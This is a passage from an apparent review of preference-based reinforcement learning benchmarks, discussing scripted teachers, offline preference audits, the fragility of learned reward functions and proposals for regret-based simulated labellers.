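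The scoring method and the kind of label seem to matter little on one of the datasets in *Preference Transformer*, which mixes expert and mediocre walking by a two-legged robot. Three ways of scoring clips and two kinds of label give six results, all between 108 and 111. Training on the true reward gives 108. On one of the mazes, by contrast, the results with scripted labels alone range from 4 to 68. An average over several datasets hides this difference between them, and including datasets where neither choice matters makes any two kinds of label look more alike.

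An earlier version of the audit, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), kept only tasks in which uninformative rewards reduced performance by more than 25%. Five tasks qualified: two mazes, a traffic simulation, a robot in a kitchen, and a running robot whose recordings showed random movement. Shin and colleagues found that rewards matter most when the recordings vary widely in quality or come from several different tasks.

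They also designed tests in which the agent has to do something that no recording shows in full. In one, the recordings contain journeys between random points in a maze, and a person's comparisons favour circling the maze anticlockwise. The agent has to piece together a complete circuit from fragments of these journeys. Success depends on the learned reward, because imitating the recordings would not produce this behaviour.

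The audit makes it easier to tell whether a method has learned a useful reward, but it does not test how people judge. The 2021 version used a scripted teacher that preferred whichever clip had the higher true return, so a method could pass all five selected tasks and still rely on an assumption that fails with people.

### The case for scripted teachers

When an agent trained on human labels does badly, the cause could be the learning algorithm, careless raters, unclear instructions or a wrong model of preference. A scripted teacher whose labels exactly follow the learner's own preference model rules out all of these except the learning algorithm.

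In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) sampled labels from the partial-return model, so the assumption was true by construction. They trained an agent and a reward function together, in the usual way, on the simulated Cheetah. Then they froze the reward function and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

The first agent performed better when it practised more between rounds of comparisons, for a total of 8 million steps instead of 1 million. But the new agents trained on the resulting reward performed worse, even though the number of comparisons was the same. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the more practised agent produced mostly good clips, so the learner saw too few examples of the clumsy behaviour that new agents start with. An experiment with human raters could not have ruled out rater error as the cause.

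The finding also shows a limitation of *B-Pref*'s measure, which scores only the agent that learned alongside the reward. That agent can perform well even when the learned reward is unsuitable for training a new agent.

Scripted labels allow fair comparisons between methods that share a model of preference. PEBBLE and the 2017 method both add up rewards, so a teacher that does the same gives neither an advantage. When the methods assume different models, the comparison is no longer fair, because the teacher's rule affects which one performs best. Rejecting a method because it fails with a scripted teacher is also risky, since human labels sometimes work better, as they did on Ant and Enduro in 2017.

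### Teachers that look ahead

Most recent work still describes the teacher as preferring whichever segment has the higher reward. *TREND* (2025), a method designed to tolerate unreliable labels, defines a preference this way. One exception is *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, in which simulated people compare complete runs. The paper acknowledges that regret would be a more faithful way to label short clips, but calculating it was too difficult and computationally demanding for the paper's tasks, which have continuous states and actions.

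The scripted forecasts that Assmus and colleagues added to short clips require almost no extra computation, since the simulator has already produced the rest of the run. However, their algorithm assumes the same kind of forecast that their teacher uses, so the experiments favour it much as *B-Pref* favours methods that add up rewards. None of the rival algorithms learned from short clips, so the experiments do not show how a partial-return learner would have performed with these labels.

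Researchers built these teachers for single papers. No widely used benchmark seems to offer teachers that judge by regret or by expected future reward alongside the usual ones, though a less prominent benchmark may. Knox and colleagues released the closest substitute, which includes their code, their interface and the human answers from the delivery game.

Such teachers could be added to an existing benchmark. To estimate expected future reward, a program could run the agent several times from the end of each clip and average the true rewards. To estimate regret, it could train a strong agent on the true reward and use that agent's estimates of state and action values. Errors in those estimates would affect the labels, but human judgments of good play also contain errors.

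A benchmark could also include a teacher that uses the weights Knox and colleagues fitted to people's answers, which were −0.53 for the start value, 1 for partial return and 0.94 for the end value. This teacher would score the car about to hit the wall at −94 and the car that escapes at −2.35, so it would choose the escape. The weights come from three-step clips in a single game and may not suit other tasks, but no *B-Pref* teacher uses a rule fitted to human answers.
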